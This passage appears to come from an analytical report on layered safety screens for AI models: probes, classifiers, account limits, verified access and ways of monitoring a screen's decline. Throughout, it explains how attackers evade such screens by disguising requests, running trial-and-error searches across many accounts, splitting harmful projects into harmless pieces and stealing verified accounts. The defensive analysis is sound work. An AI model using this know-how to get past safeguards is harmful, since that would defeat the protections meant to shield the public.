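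The new classifier interrupts far fewer people, but the 85% reduction doesn't show whether it also misses more harmful requests. A provider could get the same reduction by raising the threshold, which would let more harmful requests through, or by training a classifier that better separates harmless requests from harmful ones. Anthropic says it trained a better classifier and checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. The announcement gives no figures for missed requests before or after the change, and no results from testers trying to get past the new version.

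The screening may miss only slightly more harm than before, because a question about a blood test is far from dangerous and probably never needed blocking. But the margin between blocked requests and dangerous ones is now narrower, so an evasion technique that would once have gotten answers only to everyday biology questions may now get answers closer to dual-use research. Anthropic says on its help page that it is still working to make Fable 5's safeguards more precise.

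### Why the stages should make different mistakes

If both stages react to the same features, one change to a request can get it past both. Cunningham and colleagues found that Anthropic's probe and its small text classifier together let through far fewer recorded attacks than either did alone. The pair also did better than two text classifiers combined, which cost more to run and whose scores agree more closely with each other.

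The researchers chose the weight of each score using the same attacks they used to measure the result, which makes any combination look slightly better than it is. The effect was probably small here, because equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones.

A plausible reason for the difference is that the probe reads the protected model's own activations. A sender can disguise a request so that a small classifier misses its meaning, but the protected model must still recover that meaning to give a useful answer, so some trace of it may remain in the activations. Nobody has shown that this always holds, and the bounty programme found one vulnerability in the system that uses the probe.

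Having two stages that make different mistakes helps only if the system combines their judgements in the right way. Suppose there are 100 harmful requests and each stage would catch 80 of them if it read them all.

| Overlap in what the stages miss | Caught if both stages must flag a request | Caught if either flag is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss the same 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Misses are independent | 64 | 96 |
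| No request is missed by both | 60 | 100 |

In a simple two-stage screen, the system stops a request only if both stages flag it. If the stages miss different harmful requests, the system catches fewer than either stage would alone, because the second stage cannot stop a request that the first has cleared. This happened in the web experiment, where hand-written rules placed in front of Jev cleared most of the login-bypass exploits that Jev would have caught.

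The operator can avoid most of this loss by setting the first stage's threshold low, so that it misses very little, and then using both scores to decide which escalated requests to refuse. Anthropic's screen works this way. As an example with invented scores, suppose it refuses any exchange whose weighted total (0.55 for the probe, 0.45 for the classifier) is above 2. If a disguise cuts the classifier's score from 4 to 1 but leaves the probe's at 4, the total is 2.65 and the system still refuses. If the disguise also cuts the probe's score to 1, the total is 1 and the exchange passes.

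However, a sender who can lower the probe's score below the escalation threshold avoids the classifier entirely. In tests on the recorded attacks, using the probe to select exchanges for the classifier still protected better than running the small classifier on every exchange, and it used about a hundredth of the computation. Those attackers had not adapted to the probe, so this advantage may not last.

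### Changing the criteria faster than people learn them

Criteria based on surface features can still be useful for a time if the operator replaces them often enough. Suppose attackers need 60 days on average to find a new bypass after each fix, and the operator needs 20 days to fix it. The screen then has an open bypass for 20 days out of every 80, or 25% of the time. If the operator fixed each bypass in two days, this would fall to about 3%. The calculation assumes the operator hears about each bypass immediately, which is optimistic.

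Anthropic took weeks to retrain a classifier, both after the Amazon report and for the biology update. A fix for one technique also helps less if the classifier only learns to recognise the wording of the known examples, because an attacker can change the wording again.

Operators can change the criteria much faster if the classifier reads its policy each time it runs, because they can edit the policy without new training data or retraining. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two open-weight reasoning models that work this way. The operator supplies a written policy along with the content, and the model reasons about whether the content violates it.

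OpenAI gave the models several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the verdict was right under every one. The larger model got 46.3% right, compared with 43.2% for the general model gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for the Safety Reasoner that OpenAI uses internally. Accuracy on a single policy would be higher. If there were five policies and mistakes were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each, though OpenAI does not say how many policies it used.

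OpenAI acknowledges two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, especially for complex risks. The models are also slow and expensive, so they are hard to run on all content. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to select which content goes to its own Safety Reasoner, and sometimes lets the reasoner finish after the user has received an answer.

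The second limitation restricts how much a tiered screen gains from a quick policy change. If the smaller classifiers do not select a new kind of harmful request, the reasoner never applies the new policy to it. Editing the policy can raise *r* within minutes, but raising *q* may still require retraining or readjusting the first stage.

An explicit policy does not guarantee correct verdicts. LatchBio gave gpt-oss-safeguard a policy that explicitly covered attempts to conceal what a dangerous biological construct was. The model often mentioned the policy and the possibility of dual use in its reasoning, but it judged the request harmless in 84% of the trials with hazardous tasks. LatchBio tried only one policy text, so a more detailed one might have worked better.

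Because the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard are public, anybody can download the model, guess at an operator's policy and test requests privately, much as attackers could practise on Clef in the web experiment. Operators can make that practice less reliable by keeping their policy private and editing it often. Edits help most when they change how the model judges the content, since a new list of suspicious words would be as easy to avoid as the old one.

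### A theoretical limit on weak filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, whatever criteria it uses.

The proof assumes that the filter can learn from examples and by querying the model, but has no access to the model's weights or internal workings when it checks a prompt. It also assumes that the filter lets most harmless prompts through, and that there are many different harmless prompts. Finally, it assumes that there are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but take a fixed amount of computation to solve, even with many computers. Most cryptographers consider it plausible that such puzzles exist, but nobody has proved it.

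Against such prompts, a first stage does no better than random selection (*q* = *e*), however strong the second stage is. Reviewing more requests at random would help, but only if the second stage can recognise the prompts.

This worst-case result shows that filtering fails for some models, but Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. The result does not show that Claude or GPT-6 Astra is such a model, or that a real attacker could find the right prompts. A filter that cannot catch every possible harmful request could still catch nearly all the ones people actually send.

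The conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), defends the proof's relevance by arguing that a company filtering prompts for someone else's model cannot inspect it, so the filter should work whatever the model contains. Ball and colleagues also point out that real models sometimes behave differently in use than in training, which makes an unusual hidden mode less far-fetched.

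They conclude that filtering needs about as much computing power as the model itself, along with access to its internals. This is a reasonable requirement for a guarantee against every possible prompt, but the proof does not show that a filter that uses less computing power gives little practical protection. The proof also does not directly cover Anthropic's probe, because the probe reads the model's activations. The probe adds very little computation of its own, but it can use the results of all the model's computation. It is an open question whether that is enough to escape the limit, since the proof establishes what fails without access to the internals, but not what succeeds with it.

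Ball and colleagues also prove that filters that read the answer can fail, even with more computing power than the model. This happens only when the harm is extremely difficult to judge, for example because the damage appears long after somebody acts on the answer. They accept that filtering is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Screening is therefore more promising for instructions that a specialist would immediately identify as dangerous than for a business plan whose harmful effects nobody can foresee.

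## How can learning by trial and error be made costly?

Working out a screen's criteria from outside often takes hundreds of trial requests. In the web experiment, fewer than half of the attacks got past Jev, even with 300 queries each. An operator can't prevent these trials, but it can limit their number, charge for them, and trace them to whoever made them.

Large searches for jailbreaks can take a lot of computing. OpenAI ran automated searches for new jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra and its safeguards. One measured part of this automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model under attack, or $400,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then took steps to block them. OpenAI's testers could read the model's reasoning and the internal policies, so an outsider might need to search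 for longer.

### How many accounts a search uses up

Suppose a method needs 300 trial requests and the provider closes an account at its tenth flag. If the screen flags a share *f* of the trials, the number of accounts the search uses up is

300 × *f* / 10 = 30 × *f*

The table adds two invented prices: $1 for an account that needs only an email address, and $200 for one that needs a verified identity, which the attacker would have to buy, borrow or steal.

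| Share of trials flagged | Flags in 300 trials | Accounts needed | Cost with email accounts | Cost with verified accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 30 | $30 | $6,000 |
| 50% | 150 | 15 | $15 | $3,000 |
| 20% | 60 | 6 | $6 | $1,200 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | $3 | $600 |
| 2% | 6 | 1 | $1 | $200 |

Closing an attacker's accounts achieves almost nothing if a new one costs a dollar. Identity checks raise that price and make it harder to start again. If the provider recognises half of the attacker's new accounts and closes them before they are useful, a search that needed 15 accounts will need 30. If it recognises 90%, the search will need 150.

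Getting round the limit by being cautious is harder than the bottom row suggests, because the sender learns very little from a trial that will almost certainly pass. A yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information when both outcomes are equally likely, and only about 0.14 bits when one of them has a 2% chance. Learning as much from cautious trials as from 300 evenly balanced ones would therefore take about 2,100 requests. The cautious search would collect about 42 flags and need five accounts instead of 15, but it would take seven times as many requests.

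A ten-flag limit would rarely affect ordinary users. At the 0.05% refusal rate of Anthropic's screen for Sonnet 4.5, someone who sends ten requests a day would get about two refusals a year. But a security researcher who sends 50 requests a day and has 5% of them flagged would lose their account in four days.

### Charging for refusals

Anthropic now charges for some requests that it refuses to answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company bills for requests refused before any output if a classifier for biology, distillation or frontier model development triggered the refusal. The company says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same policy for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

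These categories had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Early refusals are free in other categories, including cybersecurity, where Anthropic tells Fable 5 users to expect frequent switches to a weaker model. This distinction is sensible because charging for refusals is fairer when fewer of them are mistakes.

The charge is probably too small to stop a determined attacker. If a refused request cost two cents, the 150 refusals in the example would cost $3. At that price, all 198,000 attempts on the newest system in Anthropic's bounty programme would have cost just under $4,000, far less than the top reward of $35,000. The charge matters more for automated searches that make millions of attempts. It also means the attacker needs a working payment method, which can help the provider link accounts.

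Honest users can be charged for refusals triggered by text they didn't write. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so a web page that an agent opens can trigger a refusal. If the conversation then switches to a weaker model, Anthropic charges separately for that model's answer, though it gives a credit for part of the extra processing. A provider that bills for refusals also earns some income from mistaken ones. Refunds would correct this, but someone would have to review each claim, and attackers could file claims too.

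### Slowing the search down

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make in a given time. At 100 requests a day, 300 trials take three days and 2,100 take three weeks, during which the provider may change the criteria. An attacker can finish sooner by using several accounts at once, so rate limits work best where accounts are hard to get.

Providers already have rate limits, mostly for other reasons. OpenAI describes its limits as a way to ensure fair and reliable access. A general limit strict enough to hinder trial and error would also inconvenience programmers, since an agent working on ordinary code can make hundreds of requests in an hour.

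A limit on refusals would be more precise than a limit on requests. For example, after a user's third refusal in a day, a provider could pause their requests of that kind for an hour. But honest users also try again, and according to Anthropic's help page, editing the message before retrying often helps. The provider would have to distinguish users fixing an awkwardly worded question from users searching for the boundary, and the two may look the same after only two or three attempts.

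### Delaying the penalty and explaining less

With delayed enforcement, the provider blocks harmful answers immediately but waits before it acts against the account. Similarly, makers of online games often ban cheaters in batches so that a cheat's developer finds it harder to tell what gave the cheat away. A delay also lets investigators see what the person is trying to do and which other accounts belong to them.

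The drawback of delaying account closure is that the attacker can run more trials on each account. In the example with a limit of 100 requests a day, an attacker finishes 300 trials in three days. If the provider takes a week to close accounts, one account is enough for the whole search, whatever the flag rate. Delay also hides only the rule for closing accounts, so users who see each refusal can still learn about the rule for requests. Delay is therefore more useful when the provider already blocks the dangerous answers reliably and wants to find the people behind a campaign.

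Telling senders less about why a request was blocked should also lengthen their search for one that gets through. If a refusal could have come from the model or from any of several classifiers, the sender has to run extra trials to find out which. OpenAI said that the stage-by-stage feedback it gave four outside firms testing Astra let them probe weak points far more systematically. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. The test had no comparison group without the feedback, so it doesn't show how many trials the feedback saved.

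### Judging an account by its history

Several flags together can be informative even if each one means little. Suppose a screen flags 1% of an honest user's requests and 5% of an attacker's. After 200 requests, the honest user averages two flags and the attacker ten. A provider that acts once a user reaches seven flags would catch about 88% of attackers and 0.4% of honest users.

At those rates, most accounts that reach seven flags would belong to honest users when attackers are rare. With a million honest accounts and 100 attackers, about 4,300 honest users would reach seven flags, along with 88 attackers. The calculation also assumes that all honest users are equally likely to be flagged, but in practice the 4,300 would include a disproportionate number of biologists and security professionals.

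It therefore makes sense to look more closely at an account with a high score before banning it. OpenAI may review the account, apply stricter blocking to it, withdraw its access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or ask the user to apply for trusted access. It reserves suspensions and bans for more serious concerns. Repeated attempts to chain exploits can count against an account even if each request is dual-use.

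Astra applies stricter refusals to higher-risk accounts, and these cover most dual-use cyber work. They also make those accounts unreliable for trial and error, because the person is now testing a different boundary from the one other users face.

Account trust signals are facts about an account that help predict whether its owner will misuse a model. They might include its age, its payment history or a verified identity. Anthropic is working such signals into its safeguards but doesn't list them. They can let a provider interrupt established customers less often, but they put new customers at a disadvantage, and an attacker can buy or steal an old account.

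Account scores work poorly when many people share one account. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's API may send requests from thousands of its own customers. OpenAI lets such companies attach a safety identifier to each request, so it can act against one end user without cutting off the rest.

### Harm in harmless-looking pieces

A rule applied to one request at a time cannot catch a harmful project whose parts all look like ordinary work. If honest users send the same requests, the rule must either allow those requests for everyone or block them for everyone. A stronger second stage does not help if it also evaluates each request alone.

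In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude by splitting the work into tasks that each looked harmless. OpenAI now assesses cyber risk for whole operations and campaigns. Its threat model for Astra includes users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools.

Reviewing a user's whole history helps because a combination of requests can be rare even when each part is common. Suppose a harmful project needs five kinds of request, and 2% of users send each kind in a given month. If the five were unrelated, only about one user in 300 million would send all five that month.

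The five kinds of request are related because some people do security work for a living. Suppose a service has a million users, including 5,000 security professionals who each have a 50% chance of sending each kind of request. About 156 of them will send all five. The request history narrows a million users down to fewer than 200, but it may not show which of them have permission to test the systems they are working on.

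An account's history also may not include all of an attacker's requests. If the attacker sends each of the five requests from a different account, each history contains only one harmless-looking request. The provider then has to link the accounts, for instance through payment details or similar content. It cannot see anything the attacker sends to another company.

Some requests leave little history to review. OpenAI's monitor for agents that exceed their instructions cannot link some API requests into one record, because those requests have no lasting conversation identifier. Later review is similarly difficult for customers with zero data retention, whose content the provider does not store.

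OpenAI has improved how its safeguards use context from several conversations, and says it widened the monitoring context for high-risk users in particular. If a provider gave only high-risk users this wider review, someone whose individual requests all looked harmless might never qualify for it. Reviewing the full histories of a few randomly chosen accounts would reduce this problem.

How much splitting helps an attacker also depends on the project. In biology, OpenAI is less worried about a single answer getting through, because it expects a novice to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. Each step adds to the history. A cyberattack may need much less help if one answer contains a working exploit.

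### Verified access

Some requests are dangerous from one person and routine from another, so providers have started to check who is asking. Under verified access, they give vetted users capabilities that the screen blocks for everyone else.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks such as penetration testing. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations in the programme, and OpenAI planned to open the model to paying customers within days.

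What users can do depends heavily on their tier. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports an internal OpenAI test on advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2% through the Blue tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for the Red tier, completed 95%.

When OpenAI tested Astra with Blue access for the system card, the model completed 92% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, compared with 2.4% under standard safeguards. But in late November 2026, OpenAI listed Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as having standard safeguards for Blue users. Only Red users got fewer refusals on either model, and OpenAI said it was working to extend this to Blue users of Astra.

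Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three. The table shows both programmes as they stood in late November and early December.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals for defensive work on some models, but not Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on Astra, and specialised cyber models |
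| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids |

Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for the highest tier. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain off limits in all three tiers. Both companies also have separate biology programmes open to vetted organisations.

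Verified access moves part of the screening from requests to people. Attackers can adapt to this too, by lying on an application or taking over a verified account. A stolen account can be more useful to them than a successful trial-and-error search, because it has looser limits and needs no trials. OpenAI's threat model includes compromised trusted identities for this reason.

Both companies therefore require stronger account security. Individuals in Daybreak need a physical security key, which a thief can't copy remotely. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says the API for GPT-6 Cyber, the company's newest specialised model, accepts requests only from approved internet addresses by default. In Anthropic's Defense Access, API keys expire within seven days, so a key stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average. From 15 December, the tier no longer allows such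 keys.

Limiting the number of users also helps. If each account had a 1% chance of falling into the wrong hands in a year, an organisation with 75 users would have a 53% chance of losing at least one. With 25 users, the chance would be 22%. The 1% figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a company might keep the most powerful tier small.

Someone who steals an account belonging to a member of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* would still face monitoring. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data, and an October version of the program also required human review of automated safety flags by default. But a skilled attacker using a penetration tester's account would be hard to spot, because the owner's normal work already looks like an attack.

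### Mistakes, privacy and exclusion

Verification adds a second kind of false positive, in which the provider wrongly rejects a person rather than a request. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue while correcting an error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not guarantee they would regain access.

Applicants who fail the identity check may never find out why. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. Keeping those details private makes it harder for impostors to learn what to fake, but gives honest applicants little basis for an appeal. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. OpenAI's description of its account enforcement includes no figures for suspensions or successful appeals, so outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI makes mistakes.

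Approval can also be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and approved for access within three hours. The newsletter gives the impression that published research and a link to a known organisation counted in an applicant's favour. This is a single case from before the October changes. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

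People without such a record are at a disadvantage. To qualify for Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions and to anyone under 18, and individuals need a paid plan. Anthropic wrote on its October page that it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also considered whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access.

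These rules may exclude a self-taught researcher in a poor country more reliably than a state-backed group that can set up a company and wait a year. The researcher can still use the ordinary models, but with more refusals.

Even applicants who are accepted give up considerable privacy. Individuals applying to Anthropic's programme need a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Because the company retains data, it can read users' work, which might include a client's unpatched vulnerabilities that would be valuable to a thief. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud systems they control, but that option wasn't generally available in early December. Organisations with an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can already use the programme without data retention.

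## How can an operator tell that the screen is losing effect?

Counting flags does not show that the screen is losing effect, because a harmful request that the first stage clears leaves the same record as a harmless one. In the earlier example of 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, a screen with a *q* of 95% and an *r* of 90% stops about 86 harmful requests. If people adapt until *q* is 30%, it stops 27. Total refusals fall from 5,000 to about 4,940, which is less than the day-to-day variation of about 70 expected from chance alone.

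If confirmed cases fell by two thirds, investigators who checked every refusal still couldn't tell whether attackers were getting past the first stage or had given up. Measuring the second stage's accuracy wouldn't settle this either, because that stage may still catch 90% of the harmful requests it receives.

A gap of this kind can stay open for a long time. Kisielewicz and colleagues cite research that found attacks on undisclosed software flaws lasted 312 days on average.

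### Checking a sample of cleared requests

To find out what the first stage misses, the operator has to look at what it clears. Random review, which can also deter long campaigns, provides the data. Let *F* be the number of harmful requests that the second stage catches among escalated traffic, and *M* the number it catches in a random share *s* of cleared traffic. Then

*q* ≈ *F* / (*F* + *M* / *s*)

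With a *q* of 30%, *F* is 27 a day. A 1% sample finds an average of 0.63 a day, which scales up to 63, and 27 / (27 + 63) gives 30%. The second stage's recall cancels out as long as it is the same for escalated and cleared requests. If it were 90% for escalated requests but only 45% for the better-disguised ones that the first stage clears, the formula would give 46% and overstate how well the screen was working.

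In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and in academia did a check of this kind on a two-stage research system. The system looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over their personal decisions, and for related signs such as emotional dependence. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant conversations, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest.

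To test the screener, they ran both models on every one of 5,000 conversations that users had submitted with feedback. The screener dropped 78.4% of all conversations and 12.07% of those in which Opus found moderate or severe signs. Its *q* was therefore about 88% at an escalated share of 21.6%, about four times what random selection would achieve at that share.

Nobody in those conversations was trying to evade the screener, so the 12% doesn't measure adaptation. It may not hold for ordinary traffic either. The screener let through only 7.35% of 1.5 million random conversations, so the feedback conversations were clearly a different mix. Opus is also an imperfect reference. In a separate test, its severity rating matched a human's exactly in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%.

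### How many reviews it takes

Five thousand conversations were enough because the signs were fairly common, but dangerous requests are much rarer. If 1 cleared request in 100,000 is harmful, reviewing 5,000 will probably turn up none, and reviewing 300,000 will turn up about three. Even with three cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 480,000 to 1 in 34,000.

Finding no harmful requests is even less informative. If a share *p* of cleared requests is harmful, the chance of finding none in *n* reviews is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 / *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. An operator who finds none in 10,000 reviews can therefore conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.03%. With 9.45 million cleared requests a day, the screen could still be missing about 2,800 harmful ones, 28 times as many as the example contains in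 total.

A screen can have a low failure rate across all conversations and still miss many of the risky ones. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot with a two-stage screen for suicide and self-harm risk. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash. Clinicians read 600 random conversations and found six with signs of risk. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six, so the rule of three gives an upper bound on failures of 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the conversations showed signs of risk, so the bound would allow Ash to fail in half of the conversations that did.

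In the same audit, another AI model read 20,000 conversations and flagged 800. The screen had caught 456 of these, and clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed signs of risk in 80. Even if all 456 were genuine, the screen had missed 15% of the genuine cases that the model flagged. Ash had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80, so the combined system failed in only three. An operator that counted only those final failures would hardly have noticed how much the screen was missing.

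Random review can reveal a large loss of effect fairly quickly, even though it catches few attackers. The table assumes a 1% review rate and an *r* of 90%.

| Escalation recall (*q*) | Harmful requests cleared per day | Found per week, on average | Chance of finding two or more in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.3 | 4% |
| 60% | 40 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 30% | 70 | 4.4 | 93% |

If an operator treated two finds in a week as an alarm, it would have about two false alarms a year and would usually detect the fall to 30% within a week. It should count accounts rather than requests, because one busy account could produce both finds.

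Confirming the flagged cases is the harder part. At the earlier false-positive rate of 0.9%, the week's 661,500 reviews produce about 6,000 wrong flags, which take 100 hours to read at one minute each. If the readers wrongly confirm one in a thousand of these, they add six false cases a week, more than the 4.4 real ones at a *q* of 30%. At least two people should therefore read each apparent case before the operator counts it.

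### Looking where misses are likely

An operator can find more of the harmful requests that the screen missed by reviewing some groups more heavily, such as requests that scored just below the threshold. Suppose that 42 of the 70 harmful requests cleared each day are among the 1% of cleared requests with the highest scores. If the operator spends half of its 94,500 daily reviews on that group and half on everything else, it will read about 21 harmful requests a day, compared with 0.7 if it sampled all cleared requests at random. The harmful requests it finds are useful for retraining the screen.

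To estimate the total, the operator must weight each case by the number of requests it stands for, which is 2 in the high-scoring group and 198 in the rest. Without the weights, the operator would extrapolate from 21 cases in 94,500 reviews to about 2,100 missed requests a day instead of 70.

Even with the right weights, the typical error in one day's estimate of the total falls only from 83 requests to 75, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 28 harmful requests with low scores. Such requests also matter most once people adapt. If people learned to push the other 42 well below the threshold, the operator's finds would drop from 21 a day to almost none, and the screen would appear to have improved.

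Reviewing suspicious accounts more heavily has the same bias, because it misses people who have already learned to avoid flags or have opened new accounts. It still makes sense to check what an account sends just after a flag, since the next version of the request may have passed. But some reviews should always go to traffic that gives no cause for suspicion.

In the Ash audit, Stamatis and colleagues also checked 318 borderline conversations, which the judge had flagged in only one or two of its four runs. All three failures were among conversations it had flagged in at least three runs, so checking only the borderline ones would have missed them. The researchers later stopped sending borderline conversations to clinicians because there were too many to read.

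### Tests with known answers

An operator can measure *q* without searching for rare harmful requests by planting test requests that it knows are harmful. If it sends 300 through the live screen and the first stage escalates 285, its estimate of *q* for requests of that kind is 95%, plus or minus two or three points. Finding 300 real harmful requests by random sampling would take about 30 million reviews.

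Planted requests represent only what the operator has thought of. They are best at detecting faults, such as a classifier that stops working after an update or a rented model that changes without notice. To be realistic, they should come from ordinary-looking accounts, and reviewers should not know which requests are tests. The operator also needs to replace them regularly, or it may end up training the screen to catch those particular requests.

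If the screen still catches the planted requests while random review finds more and more misses, a likely explanation is that users have adapted to the screen. If the screen also starts missing more planted requests at the same time, a fault is more likely.

An operator can roughly estimate how the screen will handle a new type of attack by leaving a known type out of training and then testing the screen on it. In the web experiment, ModernBERT escalated nearly all path traversal attacks when it had trained on them, but only 50% to 81%, depending on the training run, when it had not. An operator can repeat this test with each type in turn before releasing a new version. The estimate is probably optimistic, because nobody designed the held-out attacks to get past the screen.

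An operator can test whether the screen responds to content or only to form by using harmless look-alikes, which copy a harmful request but replace the harmful part. A screen that escalates both versions equally often is reacting to what they share. In the web experiment, classifiers trained on older exploits recognised many new ones, but they also escalated at least half of the harmless versions. Much of their apparent success came from recognising the kind of request a scanning tool produces. Someone who sent the same attack in a different format might have got past them.

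An operator can also collect harmless look-alikes from real traffic. Kisielewicz and colleagues listed ten patterns that tend to trigger hand-written rules, searched about 64,000 harmless requests for them, and found 503 matches. They fixed the list before running any model, so they could not choose examples that favoured any particular model.

Unlike these tests, bounty programmes and hired testers involve an opponent who learns from the results. They also show how much effort a bypass takes. The time to the first success can show a trend across versions, but a single time is very noisy. Suppose testers need 60 hours to break one version and 20 hours for the next. Even if both versions were equally strong and success were equally likely in every hour, the second time would be a third of the first or less in a quarter of such comparisons.

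The comparison is more reliable if the questions, rewards and access stay the same, which they did not in Anthropic's programme. Testers also have better tools each year. Having some of them attack the old version again would help the operator tell whether the screen has weakened or the testers have improved.

### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long used random audits to check the secret formula it uses to select tax returns for audit. The formula gives each return a score that predicts whether an audit would change the tax owed. According to *The audit lottery, or preparing for the TCMP audit*, the IRS updated the formula using results from a programme that thoroughly examined randomly chosen returns. Auditing only high-scoring returns would have revealed little about evasion on low-scoring ones. *The IRS's Intensified Audit Attack* reports that the IRS revived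 the programme in 2002 as the National Research Program.

The IRS also reviews some groups more heavily than others. Its National Research Program sorts tax returns into 88 groups by features such as reported income, according to *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). For the 2017 tax year, the odds of selection ranged from 1 in 58,692 in the largest group described to 1 in 138 in the group with the highest odds.

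Taxpayers report their own income, so they influence which income group they fall into. *Tax Gap* (2024), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimates that 37% of taxpayers who reported losses or no income moved into a higher income category after an audit. So hiding income can also lower a person's chance of being audited, much as disguising a request can move it out of the high-scoring group that an operator watches most closely.

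The examiners also miss some underreporting. They detected an average of $145 billion a year in underreporting by individuals for 2014 to 2016. The IRS compared examiners with one another, estimated what the best of them would have found in every audit, and raised the figure to $278 billion. This correction leaves out whatever all the examiners miss. In a trial, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally identified different problems from the programme's usual examiners.

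The IRS says it is hard to check the correction directly because it cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. An AI operator, however, can have two reviewers or two different models read the same exchange. If they often disagree, *r* is probably lower than the operator thinks, which would make the estimate of missed harm too low.

Random selection also has to be credible. In 2022, after a news report questioned whether some audits were random, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) checked how the IRS had made its selections. The IRS starts from a seed, a number that determines a list of random numbers, and assigns each return the next number on the list. It audits the return if that number is no higher than the sampling rate for the return's group. A contractor repeated the draw from the recorded seed and got the same returns.

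But the IRS had then cut each sample from more than 10,900 returns to 4,000 without recording the new seeds beforehand. Somebody could have tried several seeds and kept one that left particular taxpayers in the sample. TIGTA found no misconduct but could not rule this out from the records. An AI operator could avoid this doubt by giving its seed to an outside auditor before each draw and keeping it secret from users, who might otherwise predict the selection.

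Cost and delay are the programme's main weaknesses. Limited resources shrank the sample from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000. The estimate for 2014 to 2016 came out in October 2022, six years after the last year it covered. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* (2026) reports that auditing and collections staff fell by almost 10,000 between the 2024 fiscal year and January 2026.

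The IRS has also been slow to act on what it learns. GAO says the agency had not followed earlier advice to link the random audits to its enforcement work, and Tax Notes reports that TIGTA advised updating the scoring formulas more often. The IRS now uses AI models to choose some audits. In response to TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), it agreed, subject to staffing, to recommendations meant partly to correct drift in those models.

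### A monitoring procedure

An operator is more likely to act on its measurements if it decides in advance how it will respond to each result. The numbers below fit the example with 10 million requests a day, and a real operator would replace them after measuring its own traffic for a few months.

| What to measure | How often | Result that triggers action | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation of 300 planted requests | Weekly, and after any change to either stage | 275 or fewer escalated | Look for a fault and undo any recent change |
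| Harmful requests in a random 1% of cleared traffic | Weekly | Confirmed cases from two or more accounts | Raise random review to 5%, and retrain if the misses continue |
| Scores of the missed requests | Whenever there are confirmed cases | Most are just below the threshold | Lower the threshold and block a wider safety margin |
| Scores of the missed requests | Whenever there are confirmed cases | Most are far below the threshold | Retrain on the new examples |
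| Second opinions on reviewed exchanges | Monthly | Reviewers find harm that the second stage missed | Improve the second stage and revise the estimate of *q* |
| Harmless look-alikes and held-out attack types | Before each release | Look-alikes escalated almost as often as real attacks, or a held-out type mostly cleared | Retrain on matched pairs and more varied attacks |
| Attacks by outside testers | Before each release and twice a year | A bypass that works on many harmful questions | Widen the margin at once, then retrain |

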